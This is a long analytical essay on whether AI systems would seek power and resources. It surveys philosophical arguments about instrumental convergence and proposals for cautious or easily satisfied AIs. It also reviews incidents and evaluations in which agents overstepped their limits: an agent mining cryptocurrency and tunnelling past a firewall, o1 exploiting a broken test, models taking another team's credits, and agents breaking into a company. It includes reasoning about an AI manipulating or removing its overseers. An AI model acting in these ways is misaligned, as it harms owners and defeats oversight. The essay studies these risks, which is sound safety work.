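The philosopher David Thorstad makes the most detailed case against relying on the theorems, which he first set out in a working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often conflate: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the others. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

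That reply doesn't work for an agent that cares only about paperclips. But it does show that the theorems aren't enough on their own, because someone still has to explain why an AI would care about so little besides paperclips. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a related point about degrees of ambition. They note that states seek power, but a state won't necessarily obliterate all its competitors, since it may give at least some weight to the people who live in them.

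Thorstad also objects that the theorems address an AI's reluctance to be switched off, which helps to explain why people might fail to stop an AI that was trying to disempower them but isn't a reason to expect an AI to try. Drawing on Gallow, he adds that keeping options open needn't mean taking everything, and suggests that disempowering humanity might reduce an AI's options by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

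One of his objections is a thought experiment called Dreamland. He replaces the robot's left-hand room with ten almost identical rooms, in all of which it does nothing but count sheep. Going left is now best for ten out of thirteen reward functions instead of one out of four. The robot can move freely between these rooms but can never leave them, so it is effectively switched off. If the theorems are a good guide to what AIs will do, designers can remove the danger by building a Dreamland. A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible AI would value the ten rooms alike because they are much the same. But then the number of rooms doesn't predict what the AI will do, and the original argument depended on counting rooms.

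A defender could still argue that some differences matter to almost any goal. For example, a world with a thousand tonnes of steel can contain more paperclips than a world with ten. That seems right, but it is a claim about which goals AIs are likely to have. The argument then depends again on Omohundro's and Bostrom's original reasons, and less on the count of goals.

Finally, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about real agents by rearranging goals. A person who values helping an old lady across the road and hates the idea of robbing her could, on paper, have had those values reversed, but it doesn't follow that the person nearly became a robber. Similarly, training might make some goals much more likely than others. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, refused when he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure.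 This is encouraging about the model's grasp of morality, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means.

### An argument without random goals

Clark avoids the dispute about random goals by arguing from any single goal that takes time to achieve. As long as people can switch an AI off or change its goal, there is some chance that they will. Suppose a paperclip AI expects to make a million paperclips if nobody interferes, and there is a 5% chance that people will intervene and reduce that total by 800,000. The risk of intervention then lowers its output by 40,000 paperclips on average. Other things being equal, it would make more paperclips if people became less likely to intervene. The same calculation works for cakes or proofs, so Clark doesn't need to ask how common each goal is.

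The conclusion requires the AI to see an intervention as a pure loss rather than a useful correction of its mistakes. An AI that is unsure about its goal, or expects people to catch its errors, may welcome their oversight. The AI must also be able to achieve its goal without human welfare. An AI whose goal is human welfare could not achieve it by getting rid of humanity. Clark argues that such an AI could still gain by manipulating the few people with the authority to stop it, because their loss would hardly affect the welfare of billions.

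The comparison also assumes that people would keep supplying the AI with the same things whatever it did. If it attacked its overseers and lost its electricity, it might make far fewer paperclips than if it had put up with them. Clark lists four things an AI could do about the threat of human intervention: comply, make itself indispensable, influence the overseers or remove them. Which is best depends on what the AI would have to give up for each. If it would lose more than it gained from any of them, it has a reason to regret that people can intervene but no reason to act on that regret.

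Clark admits that under these conditions the claim is close to true by definition. He concedes to Gallow that "direction without magnitude" gives an incentive, not a prediction. In the example, the incentive is worth at most 40,000 paperclips, and it would be worth only 400 if the chance of intervention were 0.05%. The argument also concerns control over a small number of people, so it gives the AI no direct reason to want copper or land, although it might want them for defence.

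### Can a simple model test the claim?

Researchers can prove much only about simple models, and perhaps no simple model can settle a question about the real world. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine this problem for the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme. They don't say whether they believe it.

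Kovarik and colleagues compare the problem to an argument about whether a rocket will miss the Moon. If someone says it will miss because the Moon moves, a model in which the Moon stands still can't test that claim. They apply the same standard to a common argument that AI would cause human extinction. A useful model must let the agent dismantle almost anything, and must include outcomes that represent the end of humanity. It can't reduce what people care about to basic labels such as "help" and "harm", because part of the argument is that what people care about is hard to specify. It must also contain at least one way round whatever restrictions people place on the agent. The agent might act through other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that are part of its world, or exploit something its designers didn't know about.

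The Bit Universe meets some of these requirements, since the agent can burn any cell. But nobody else acts in it, the agent can't copy itself, and its designers know every rule. Adding the missing features would make the model more realistic but much harder to analyse. Kovarik and colleagues therefore suggest that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether the risk of extinction by AI is real. Experiments may not solve this, because a realistic one could require building the powerful AI that people are worried about.

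They have shown that an adequate model would probably be very complicated, but not that it is impossible. They also think researchers may be able to divide the problem into parts and study each with a manageable model. Gathering resources seems a good part to study this way, because an AI can take a little more computing time than its owners intended without endangering anyone.

### What the proofs leave to evidence

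The firmest result on resources is from Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who show that whether most goals favour gathering them depends on how much an AI would use up in doing so. Their result also rules out the idea that an AI would leave people alone simply because it has nothing against them. But the proof is consistent both with an AI that strips the whole Earth and with one that finds most of the Earth too well defended to be worth attacking.

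To find out which is more likely, one needs to know what goals training gives to AIs, what they can do, and how hard it would be for them to take resources from owners who notice and respond. None of the theorems includes an estimate of that difficulty, so they can't show whether competition would constrain a runaway AI.

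## Would a very intelligent AI have a single goal that is never satisfied?

Whether an AI would fight owners who defend their property depends partly on what it wants and how much would be enough. In the paperclip story, the AI's goal is arbitrary, because greater intelligence does not improve it, and unlimited, because no number of paperclips is enough. Critics have disputed both assumptions. If great intelligence led to decent goals, a superintelligence might still spread through the solar system, but it would try not to kill anyone. If its goal had a limit, it might not spread at all.

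### Is it stupid to want only paperclips?

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the AI in the story isn't really intelligent. In a passage reprinted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he writes that a system pursuing one goal and oblivious to every other, such as not turning people into paperclips, would be "artificially stupid". He adds that no technologically sophisticated society would invent such a system and give it power.

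But Pinker has also described goals as "extraneous to the intelligence itself", in an answer for the website Edge quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). If he is right about that, it's hard to call an AI stupid because of its goals. It would be stupid if it failed to notice that its factories were killing people, or that people would object. The AI in the story notices both, but they matter to it only as possible obstacles.

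His claim about what a society would build is more serious, but it assumes that people can tell what goal a system has before they give it power. In the story, people build a paperclip maximiser by mistake.

Pinker also thinks that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto machines. The sceptic Michael Shermer repeats this in Scientific American, and suggests that a computer would need emotions to want anything. A reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that a superintelligence could be dangerous without emotions or consciousness. Instrumental convergence does not depend on a lust for power either.

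### How much does the orthogonality thesis claim?

The usual answer to Pinker is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which claims only that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple mind that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, or an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

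Some philosophers believe that there are moral facts, and that anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Perhaps a superintelligence would discover that people matter more than paperclips and change its behaviour. David Hume's theory of motivation would rule this out, because he thought that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. But Bostrom's thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. An AI's desire for paperclips might be stronger than any motivation its moral beliefs gave it. It might be superb at engineering and strategy without ever forming those beliefs. Or its mind might contain nothing like human beliefs and desires.

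Bostrom gives a similar answer about irrational goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pain, except for pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be an excellent planner. An AI that was good enough at planning could take over a steelworks whether or not its goal was rational by Parfit's standard.

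This is a good defence, but it makes the thesis a modest claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence an arbitrary goal. Someone can accept the thesis and still expect nearly every superintelligence people build to have decent goals.

### Petersen's argument for ethical AI

The philosopher Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, uses premises that Bostrom accepts to argue that decent goals are more likely than Bostrom thinks.

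He first points out that even "maximise paperclips" is vague. It doesn't specify whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips so flimsy that they snap on first use. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, the AI has to leave some paper and some people to use it. Programmers can't settle all such questions in advance, so an AI with a complicated goal has to learn the details.

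It isn't obvious how an AI could learn a final goal. If it corrects the goal because the goal fails to serve some further purpose, that purpose was its final goal all along. Petersen's solution is that the AI searches for the version of its goal that coheres best with its other aims and all its beliefs, treating every one of them as open to revision.

Petersen then tries to derive ethics from coherence. An AI that makes long-term plans has to cooperate with its future self. Because software can split and copy itself, there is no sharp line between that future self and a separate descendant with the same goals. Petersen applies this to the past too. The AI will see that its predecessors built it to pursue their goals, just as it builds its successors to pursue its own. Those predecessors include its human designers, who wanted paperclips that someone could use. Other people shaped the designers'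 goals in turn, so there is no sharp line there either, and the AI ends up trying to reconcile everybody's goals. Petersen thinks this is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

Petersen's argument is weakest when it moves from the AI's successors to its designers. An AI that wants paperclips has a reason to make its successors want them, because then there will be more paperclips. It has no similar reason to adopt its designers' goals. A woman who learns that her parents had her so that she would run the family farm doesn't have to start wanting to farm. Petersen could reply that his AI hasn't settled on a goal yet, so its designers' intentions are evidence about what the goal is. That seems right for an AI that treats its goal as an open question, but someone would have to succeed in building such an AI.

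Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, because his argument needs several plausible claims to all be true. (Six independent claims, each with an 82% chance of being true, would have about a 30% chance of all being true.) He also makes an exception for simple goals that an AI wouldn't have to learn. He accepts that people would still be in serious trouble if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, by alloy, shape and size, and that goal were enough to drive a superintelligence.

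### Understanding people without sharing their goals

Petersen quotes a worry from Bostrom's 2014 book that computer languages have no term for happiness, so a programmer would have to define it using mathematical operators and memory addresses. This is much less of a problem now that language models can work with ordinary words. If you ask a current model how many paperclips a small office needs, it is unlikely to suggest a billion. An AI that could plan to seize the power grid would surely know that the factory's owner didn't want that. Versions of the story in which the AI misreads its instructions have therefore become hard to believe.

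The story still works if the AI understands what people want, since a good con artist understands very well what his victims want. Training may also correct beliefs more reliably than goals. An AI that misjudges how people will react makes predictions that turn out to be wrong, but an AI can have the wrong goal without making any false predictions.

A language model can apparently understand a character well enough to play it on request without fully acquiring it in training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of a character that is cautious with money and other resources, and tested them on two Qwen and two Gemma models. With a description in the prompt, all four models made cautious choices at similar rates. The researchers then trained the models to behave that way without the prompt. The Gemma models came close to matching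 their prompted behaviour, but the Qwen models improved much less.

The dispute has shifted from whether an AI would understand people towards whether training makes it act on what it understands, including in situations unlike any it was trained on. Language models support the optimists' case, because designers can describe the goal they want in plain words and train towards that description. A goal as random as making paperclips looks less likely than it did in 2003, but a slightly wrong goal is still quite possible, and it too could have no limit.

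### Why not ask for a million paperclips?

*Paperclips, broad and narrow scope goals*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's argument from his 2014 book that an AI asked for exactly one million paperclips can never be completely certain it has succeeded, since it may have false memories or have hallucinated the whole job. If it values nothing except success, another check always has some value, and so does the infrastructure for it. Bostrom had already made the point in 2012 about an AI that wants only 32 paperclips.

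This AI has a limited target but maximises the probability of hitting it, so it isn't a satisficer. Suppose it has made its million paperclips and estimates a 1% chance that something went wrong. If each recount, with any repairs, removes nine tenths of the remaining risk, the first raises the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink fast but never reach zero, so the AI keeps counting unless another action would raise the probability more.

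The AI stops recounting if each recount carries a penalty. Suppose its designers subtract a millionth of the value of success for every recount. The fourth recount is worth nine millionths of that value, so the AI carries it out. The fifth is worth slightly less than one millionth, so the AI stops after four. With a penalty a thousand times smaller, it would still stop after seven.

The exact size of the penalty for using resources therefore matters much less than whether it covers everything the AI might use. If it covers only the electricity on the AI's own meter, the AI can avoid it by building a second computer elsewhere or getting another AI to do the counting.

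Other goals can limit checking, just as a cost can. The essay points out that people rarely check things forever, because they have other things to do and because some of their goals, such as preserving biodiversity, rule out using up the planet. But having several goals isn't always enough. An AI that wanted an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex might convert the Earth into computers to make sure none of them was fake.

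A time limit restrains an AI only if it is a fixed deadline. Gallow argues that an AI whose sole goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because that would delay the milk. The essay replies that the AI would fetch the milk first and might then use the Earth to confirm that it had done so. If it had to deliver the milk within ten minutes, nothing it did afterwards could change whether it had succeeded. But it would still have a reason to use whatever it could reach before the deadline, so the deadline would protect people only if the AI couldn't do much damage in that time.

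Making the AI care less about the distant future isn't enough to stop it from expanding. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources by a fixed percentage each year. This agent discounts the resources it will spend as well as those it will gain, so launching a space probe in 100 million years could still be worthwhile. Both the resources needed to launch the probe and the resources it would bring in are worth almost nothing to the agent today.

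More surprisingly, the essay suggests that a permanent quota, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year, could be safe. If the AI seized the Earth to recount this year's paperclips, people might fight back and ruin next year's production. That risk would be much bigger than the risk of a miscount after thousands of recounts. The argument seems sound as long as people can fight back. But a permanent quota also gives the AI a lasting reason to defend its factory against anyone who might close it.

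In *Can the AI be satisfied*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares imagine an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red. It could go on building defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue. They also argue that one insatiable preference is enough to make an AI insatiable, however many of its other preferences it can satisfy. People want only so much oxygen, for example, but this doesn't stop them from wanting ever more of other things.

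An AI with several goals would keep expanding if one of them could never be satisfied, unless that goal conflicted with another. If the AI also wants something that expansion would destroy, its behaviour depends on which it wants more. Having more goals makes it more likely that one of them has no limit, but also more likely that another gives the AI a reason to hold back.

A limited goal would not necessarily limit the harm to people. The AI might need a whole solar system to achieve that goal. It might also have reason to get rid of people, since they could build a rival superintelligence.

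### Would a satisficer stay a satisficer?

A true satisficer doesn't have the counting problem. If it accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of producing a million paperclips, it can stop as soon as it is that confident. However, Yudkowsky (2024) argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a satisficer might not remain one. Building a maximiser is an acceptable plan, since it would also produce at least a million paperclips, and it might be the plan that takes the satisficer the least effort.

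The satisficer's rule permits this plan but doesn't require it. An AI that takes the first acceptable plan it finds may simply run the factory for a week, which is surely easier than designing another AI. But it has to make this choice repeatedly. If each decision carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a maximiser, the chance that it would have built one after a thousand decisions would be about 63%. Designers could forbid it to build other AIs, but they would also have to stop it from rewriting itself.

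Yudkowsky also argues that AI companies select for AIs that "go hard". Companies earn more from an AI that doesn't give up, and they train their models on harder and harder problems. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would regard it as a failure and build another.

His example is o1, an OpenAI model that took a computer-security test in 2024. Because of a fault in the test, the software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found another fault, and used it to start the software with a command that revealed the secret text it had to find. Yudkowsky also mentions Stockfish, a chess program that defends its pawns tenaciously without any emotion. Building a version that gives pawns away once a win is certain would take extra design work. He thinks a limit on an AI's goals would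 similarly be an extra part, and he sees no particular reason why training would supply it.

In this argument, competition makes things worse, because firms competing for customers push one another to build more persistent AIs. *Can we just make it lazy?*, another page on the book's website, similarly argues that users don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests.

But working hard on a task is different from having an endless goal. A company wants an AI that finishes one customer's job and then starts on the next. If the AI spent a fortune on electricity to recount paperclips, the company would lose money and try to fix the problem. Commercial pressure therefore favours persistence within a task but discourages endless goals wherever the waste is visible. The o1 episode is evidence of persistence. The model found an unexpected way to get the text, but nothing in Yudkowsky's account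 suggests that it had any further goal.

He would answer that training may leave an AI with a hundred strange desires, and that a single one without a limit is enough to keep it from ever being satisfied. That could happen, but it is a guess about what training produces, and we can't tell how likely it is from the fact that companies want hard-working AIs.

### How much would the AI risk?

An AI that always wants more may still be unwilling to risk what it has. Suppose an AI can either keep a tenth of all resources safely or stake them on a gamble that leaves it with everything or nothing. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount gambles whenever its chance of winning is above 10%.

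Now suppose the AI values extra resources less the more it has, so that a share *x* of all resources is worth *x*/(*x* + 0.01). A tenth is then worth 0.909, and everything is worth 0.990. The AI gambles only if its chance of winning is above 0.909 ÷ 0.990, or about 92%.

The answer also depends heavily on how much it can keep without gambling:

| Share the AI can keep safely | Gambles above this chance if value is proportional | Gambles above this chance if value is *x*/(*x* + 0.01) |
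|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |

An AI with nothing to lose takes any chance it gets to gain more, even if its returns diminish steeply. The cautious AI with a tenth of everything would still rather have the rest, and it tries to take it once it is strong enough to be 95% sure of winning. Diminishing returns may therefore delay a takeover for years without reducing how much the AI eventually takes.

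The returns also have to diminish at the right scale. If "everything" means a large part of the universe, a tenth of the Earth's resources is a tiny share. If an AI with the same formula could safely keep only a trillionth of everything, it would gamble at odds of one in ten billion.

### Could people build an AI that is easy to satisfy?

Several researchers have proposed using diminishing returns as a safety measure. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, suggest training AIs to value wealth by the formula 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), where *w* is the AI's wealth in dollars. The value can never exceed 1, and $500 already brings it above 0.99. People could then pay the AI not to rebel, even if it wanted the money for paperclips.

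Suppose a cautious AI thinks it has a 50% chance of winning the universe by rebelling, and a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it if it cooperates. An offer of $394 would be enough to make it cooperate. If it were 90% sure of being paid, about $81 would be enough. An AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe. But if the cautious AI thought a rebellion was more likely to succeed than people were to pay, no sum would be enough.

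This AI is still a maximiser, so it doesn't have the satisficer's weakness. It has no reason to build a successor that values wealth differently, because the successor would take risks that the original AI considers bad. Thornley and MacAskill also argue that reasoning wouldn't lead it to abandon its caution. Its preferences are consistent, so nobody can exploit it through a cycle of trades, and if it dislikes each of a series of independent gambles, it also dislikes the whole series.

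Thornley and MacAskill admit that it seems unwise to prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. More worryingly, an AI with the same caution that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something even worse. They therefore advise companies not to combine this caution with the goal of maximising welfare.

Thornley and MacAskill also don't expect caution to restrain an AI that is nearly certain to succeed if it rebels. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that cautious AIs would give no warning, because they would rebel only once it was too late to stop them. The reply was that people could pay less powerful AIs to reveal that they have the wrong goals. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader of *Risk-averse AIs* asked why developers who could make a superintelligence reliably cautious couldn't also give it good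 goals. Thornley and MacAskill argue that caution is easier to train, since trainers can calculate which gamble a cautious agent should choose, and that even approximate caution would help.

Developers can train an AI to be cautious only on small gambles, but that caution has to carry over to enormous ones. In *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on choices with prizes of up to $100, then tested it on prizes far larger than the world economy. Before training, it chose the safe option in about 2% of cases. The best methods raised this to about 70%, but the model still chose the option that stands for rebellion about a third of the time. The researchers call the results "encouraging but insufficient". The gambles were also imaginary, so the results are weak evidence of what a powerful AI would do with a real one.

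The character training by Dhoot and colleagues sometimes generalised better than earlier methods. When they changed the form of the questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", their best Qwen models made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with between 46% and 57% for models trained by the earlier methods. But on the Gemma models, the earlier methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became so cautious that it rejected gambles it should have accepted.

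Another approach is to find out what an AI already wants and provide it if doing so takes few resources. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares such wants to hunger, which is harmless in people who can buy food but may lead others to steal. If an AI mostly wants high scores from its graders, developers could give it high scores as long as they don't catch it misbehaving. Suppose this gives the AI 99% of what it could hope for, and it is 90% sure that the developers will keep their word. It then has no reason to rebel unless its chance of success is above 89%.

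The plan depends on knowing what the AI wants. If 10% of its motivation were a hidden ambition to take over, that ambition might still determine what it does after the other 90% was satisfied. The AI may also not say what it wants. When the proposal's author asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6, it mostly denied having such preferences.

*We should probably install cheaply satisfied preferences within AIs* considers deliberately giving AIs a goal that takes few resources to satisfy, such as keeping a tungsten cube on the desk of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Later years count for less, so half the total value comes in the first three years. After thirty years, another year of the cube on the desk would be worth only a thousandth as much as at the start, and an AI that also wanted other things would hardly risk them for it. But an AI that wanted only the cube would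 be like the one with the red car. It would keep building defences for even the smallest gain, because it would give up nothing it cared about by doing so.

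## Have existing AI systems tried to gain resources nobody gave them?

Some have. One AI agent mined cryptocurrency on its developers' hardware while they were training it, and in July 2026 about 700 agents took part in a break-in at another company. In experiments, recent models occasionally take money or computing time that belongs to someone else. These cases are weak evidence for the broader prediction that most goals favour gathering resources, because where the purpose is reasonably clear, the AI was seeking something to get past an obstacle in a single task.

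### Four explanations

An AI may take a resource because it expects to achieve more with it. Omohundro and Bostrom predicted this kind of instrumental goal, but the same behaviour could have other causes.

In most of these cases, the AI had been trained with reinforcement learning, which makes an AI more likely to repeat what it did in high-scoring attempts. This can reinforce a useless action by chance. Suppose an agent mines cryptocurrency in four attempts, and half of its attempts succeed whether or not it mines. The chance that all four succeed is one in sixteen, and if they do, training may make mining more likely even though it contributed nothing. Over many attempts, such luck tends to even out.

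A model may also just be repeating patterns from the human text it first learned from, which includes instructions for mining cryptocurrency and stories about AIs that seize power. Or the test may be at fault, because the prompt invites the behaviour or the scoring counts a mistake as an attempt to gain resources.

More than one of these can be true at once. An agent could learn a trick by accident and later use it on purpose. But they lead to different expectations:

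| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | The AI takes resources when they would help with its task and leaves them alone when they wouldn't |
| Rewarded accident | The behaviour spreads during reinforcement learning, whether or not it is useful |
| Imitation | The model already behaves this way before reinforcement learning |
| Flawed test | The behaviour mostly disappears when researchers clarify the instructions or recheck the scoring |

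### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

ROME, a language-model agent from an Alibaba-affiliated team, writes and repairs software by running commands on a computer. According to the team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), it practises in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model based on its scores.

An AI agent diverted chips from its own training to cryptocurrency mining. It also opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let someone get around Alibaba Cloud's firewall. The firewall had reported a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like mining. The team training the agent first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred over several training runs. The team then checked its own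 records and found that the violations coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed it starting the steps that led to the traffic.

The team writes that none of this was requested in the task prompts or required for the tasks. It calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous because an instrumental action serves a goal and a side effect doesn't.

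Some press reports went further than the team's account of the incident. Oramas (2026) wrote in *Alibaba-Linked AI Agent ROME Attempts Crypto Mining and Network Tunnelling During Training* that ROME had apparently determined that more computing power and money would help it complete its tasks. The team's account doesn't include this claim or any quotes from the agent's reasoning.

heise online's *AI agent secretly mines cryptocurrency during training* reports that the team ruled out injected instructions and any other manipulation. This too is stronger than the team's account, which says only that the task prompts didn't ask for mining or for the outside connection. The team built many of its training tasks from public software repositories, and a repository can contain hidden mining code. If the agent had run someone else's installation script, the logs would also show it starting the step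 that led to the traffic. The team's word "proactively" suggests that it saw more than this, but outsiders can't tell without the logs.

No one seems to have published an independent check of the team's account. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) repeats that account, as does the OECD's *Alibaba AI Agent ROME Engages in Unauthorized Crypto Mining and Network Tunneling* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary.

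An instrumental goal is possible but has little support, because ROME's tasks were mostly programming exercises and it is hard to see how cryptocurrency would have helped with them. A rewarded accident fits the team's emphasis on reinforcement learning. Imitation is also plausible, since the team trained ROME on code from about a million repositories and on examples of system administration, and this data probably showed how people mine cryptocurrency. A flawed test is the least likely explanation, because nobody was testing for this behaviour and the firewall detected it independently.

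The team could settle much of this by publishing its logs. If ROME wrote about a use for the money before it started mining, the instrumental explanation would be much stronger. If mining became more common in some training runs but not others, without improving scores, that would suggest training had reinforced an accident. Imitation would seem more likely if the model mined just as often before reinforcement learning. Knowing who owned the account that received the coins would also help, because a stranger's account would suggest hidden code in a repository.

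### The paperclip test

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 written tasks in six categories: avoiding shutdown, hacking computers, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing to share people's goals, and deception. No category is specifically about acquiring resources, though hacking and self-copying come close. Another language model scores each response from 0 to 1, and 0.5 or more counts as instrumental behaviour.

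A model can therefore get a high score just by writing about such behaviour, and some of the prompts all but ask for it. In one, the AI is helping to organise a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt. The prompt asks for its plan, "including any steps you might take that humans may not immediately notice", so a model may look deceptive just for answering the question.

Comparing a model trained by reinforcement learning with a different model can't isolate the effect of the training, because the two usually differ in other ways as well. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by giving the same test to one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training:

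| Stage of training | Responses that counted as instrumental |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from pairs of preferred and rejected answers | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46% |
| End of reinforcement learning | 12% |

More than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began, and the rate then ended up lower than at the start. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 36% to 22% between the first and last of these stages. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the rate declined because this kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems, which gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources or deceive anyone.

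The overall fall is probably not chance. Between the first and last stages, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and only 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The percentages are much less reliable. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at the peak, which is little better than chance. The researchers also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. If the model learned to think for longer before answering, the cutoff would have removed more of its plans in the later stages, which could have lowered the rate.

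The results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more power-seeking. Imitation fits the results better, since the model gave many power-seeking responses before reinforcement learning began. But the results can't show whether the model would act on what it wrote.

### Letting the AI act

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that researchers studying power-seeking commonly measure whether a model evades human control or wins by illegitimate means, for example by overwriting a shutdown command or altering the board in a game of chess. Such experiments often don't involve resources. Two 2026 studies are more relevant because the AI controls a computer and can take things that belong to other people.

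Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, gave ten models seven tasks on simulated workplace computers. In one, the AI has to keep a cloud service running, but its team is short of credits. It can ask for more or take another team's credits without the finance department's approval. In another, the AI can get priority for a computing job by submitting it through an account that isn't its own. Other tasks offer shortcuts such as disabling shutdown controls. A program checks what the AI did, so the score depends mainly on its actions and not on a judge's reading of its words.

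The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 attempts, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models, from Google, accounted for 57 of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. More informative is how the number changed when the researchers altered the tasks. The counts below follow from the rates they report:

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 attempts |
|---|---|
| Against the rules, but useful | 4 |
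| Against the rules and useful, with critical stakes | 4 |
| Against the rules, and the honest route doesn't work | 37 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |

When the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 17 times if it was useful and only once if it wasn't. The instrumental explanation predicts this pattern. A habit that training had accidentally rewarded would probably depend less on usefulness. Imitation is harder to rule out, since people also cut corners mainly when it helps.

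The models don't seem to have had a general tendency to seek resources. In most of the cases, they tried the official route first. When permitted measures left the cloud service 500 credits short, a model called GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. GLM-5.1 broke the rules but took only what it needed for the task, which is closer to a satisficer's behaviour than a maximiser's.

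Some of the behaviour may also come from models overlooking or discounting the rules. When the researchers repeated three tasks with the honest route blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 attempts, but a reminder of the policy reduced this to 4. The study can't show that AIs with very different goals would converge on the same behaviour. To test that, researchers would have to vary the goal much more widely while keeping the available resources the same.

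To look for more open-ended behaviour, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ten maintenance tasks in a row, in which the AI could also hoard resources or give itself lasting access. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 51 of 2,800 tasks. Human reviewers rejected 11 of these, leaving 40 (1.4%). Threatening to terminate the model for poor performance didn't increase the rate. Unauthorised changes to the computer scored higher on average than resource acquisition.

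Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at nearly 6%, but some of these cases came from confusion. The model had access to the names of upcoming tasks, and after finishing one task it sometimes guessed what the next required and started without instructions. The judge counted this as an attempt to expand the model's role. Azarm and colleagues regard some of these cases as hallucination, and say the model's score would have been lower if they had counted hallucination separately.

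The test could also miss harmful behaviour. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models under test. The researchers had adjusted it not to flag unnecessary use of administrator powers where this was standard practice, and people rechecked only some of the tasks it labelled harmless.

A bigger limitation is that each task lasts at most 25 turns. In the factory example, an AI with only two periods gained nothing by investing first, and an AI with a short maintenance job also has little reason to accumulate computing power. Azarm and colleagues suggest tasks that last days or weeks. If models gathered more resources when given more time, and only when they could use those resources later, that would be much better evidence of an instrumental goal.

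### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skill. The agents had days to work on the test, ExploitGym, in which each agent must use one particular weakness in a program to obtain a secret code. According to OpenAI's summary, the models were operating under reduced safeguards, and an internal research model was mainly responsible.

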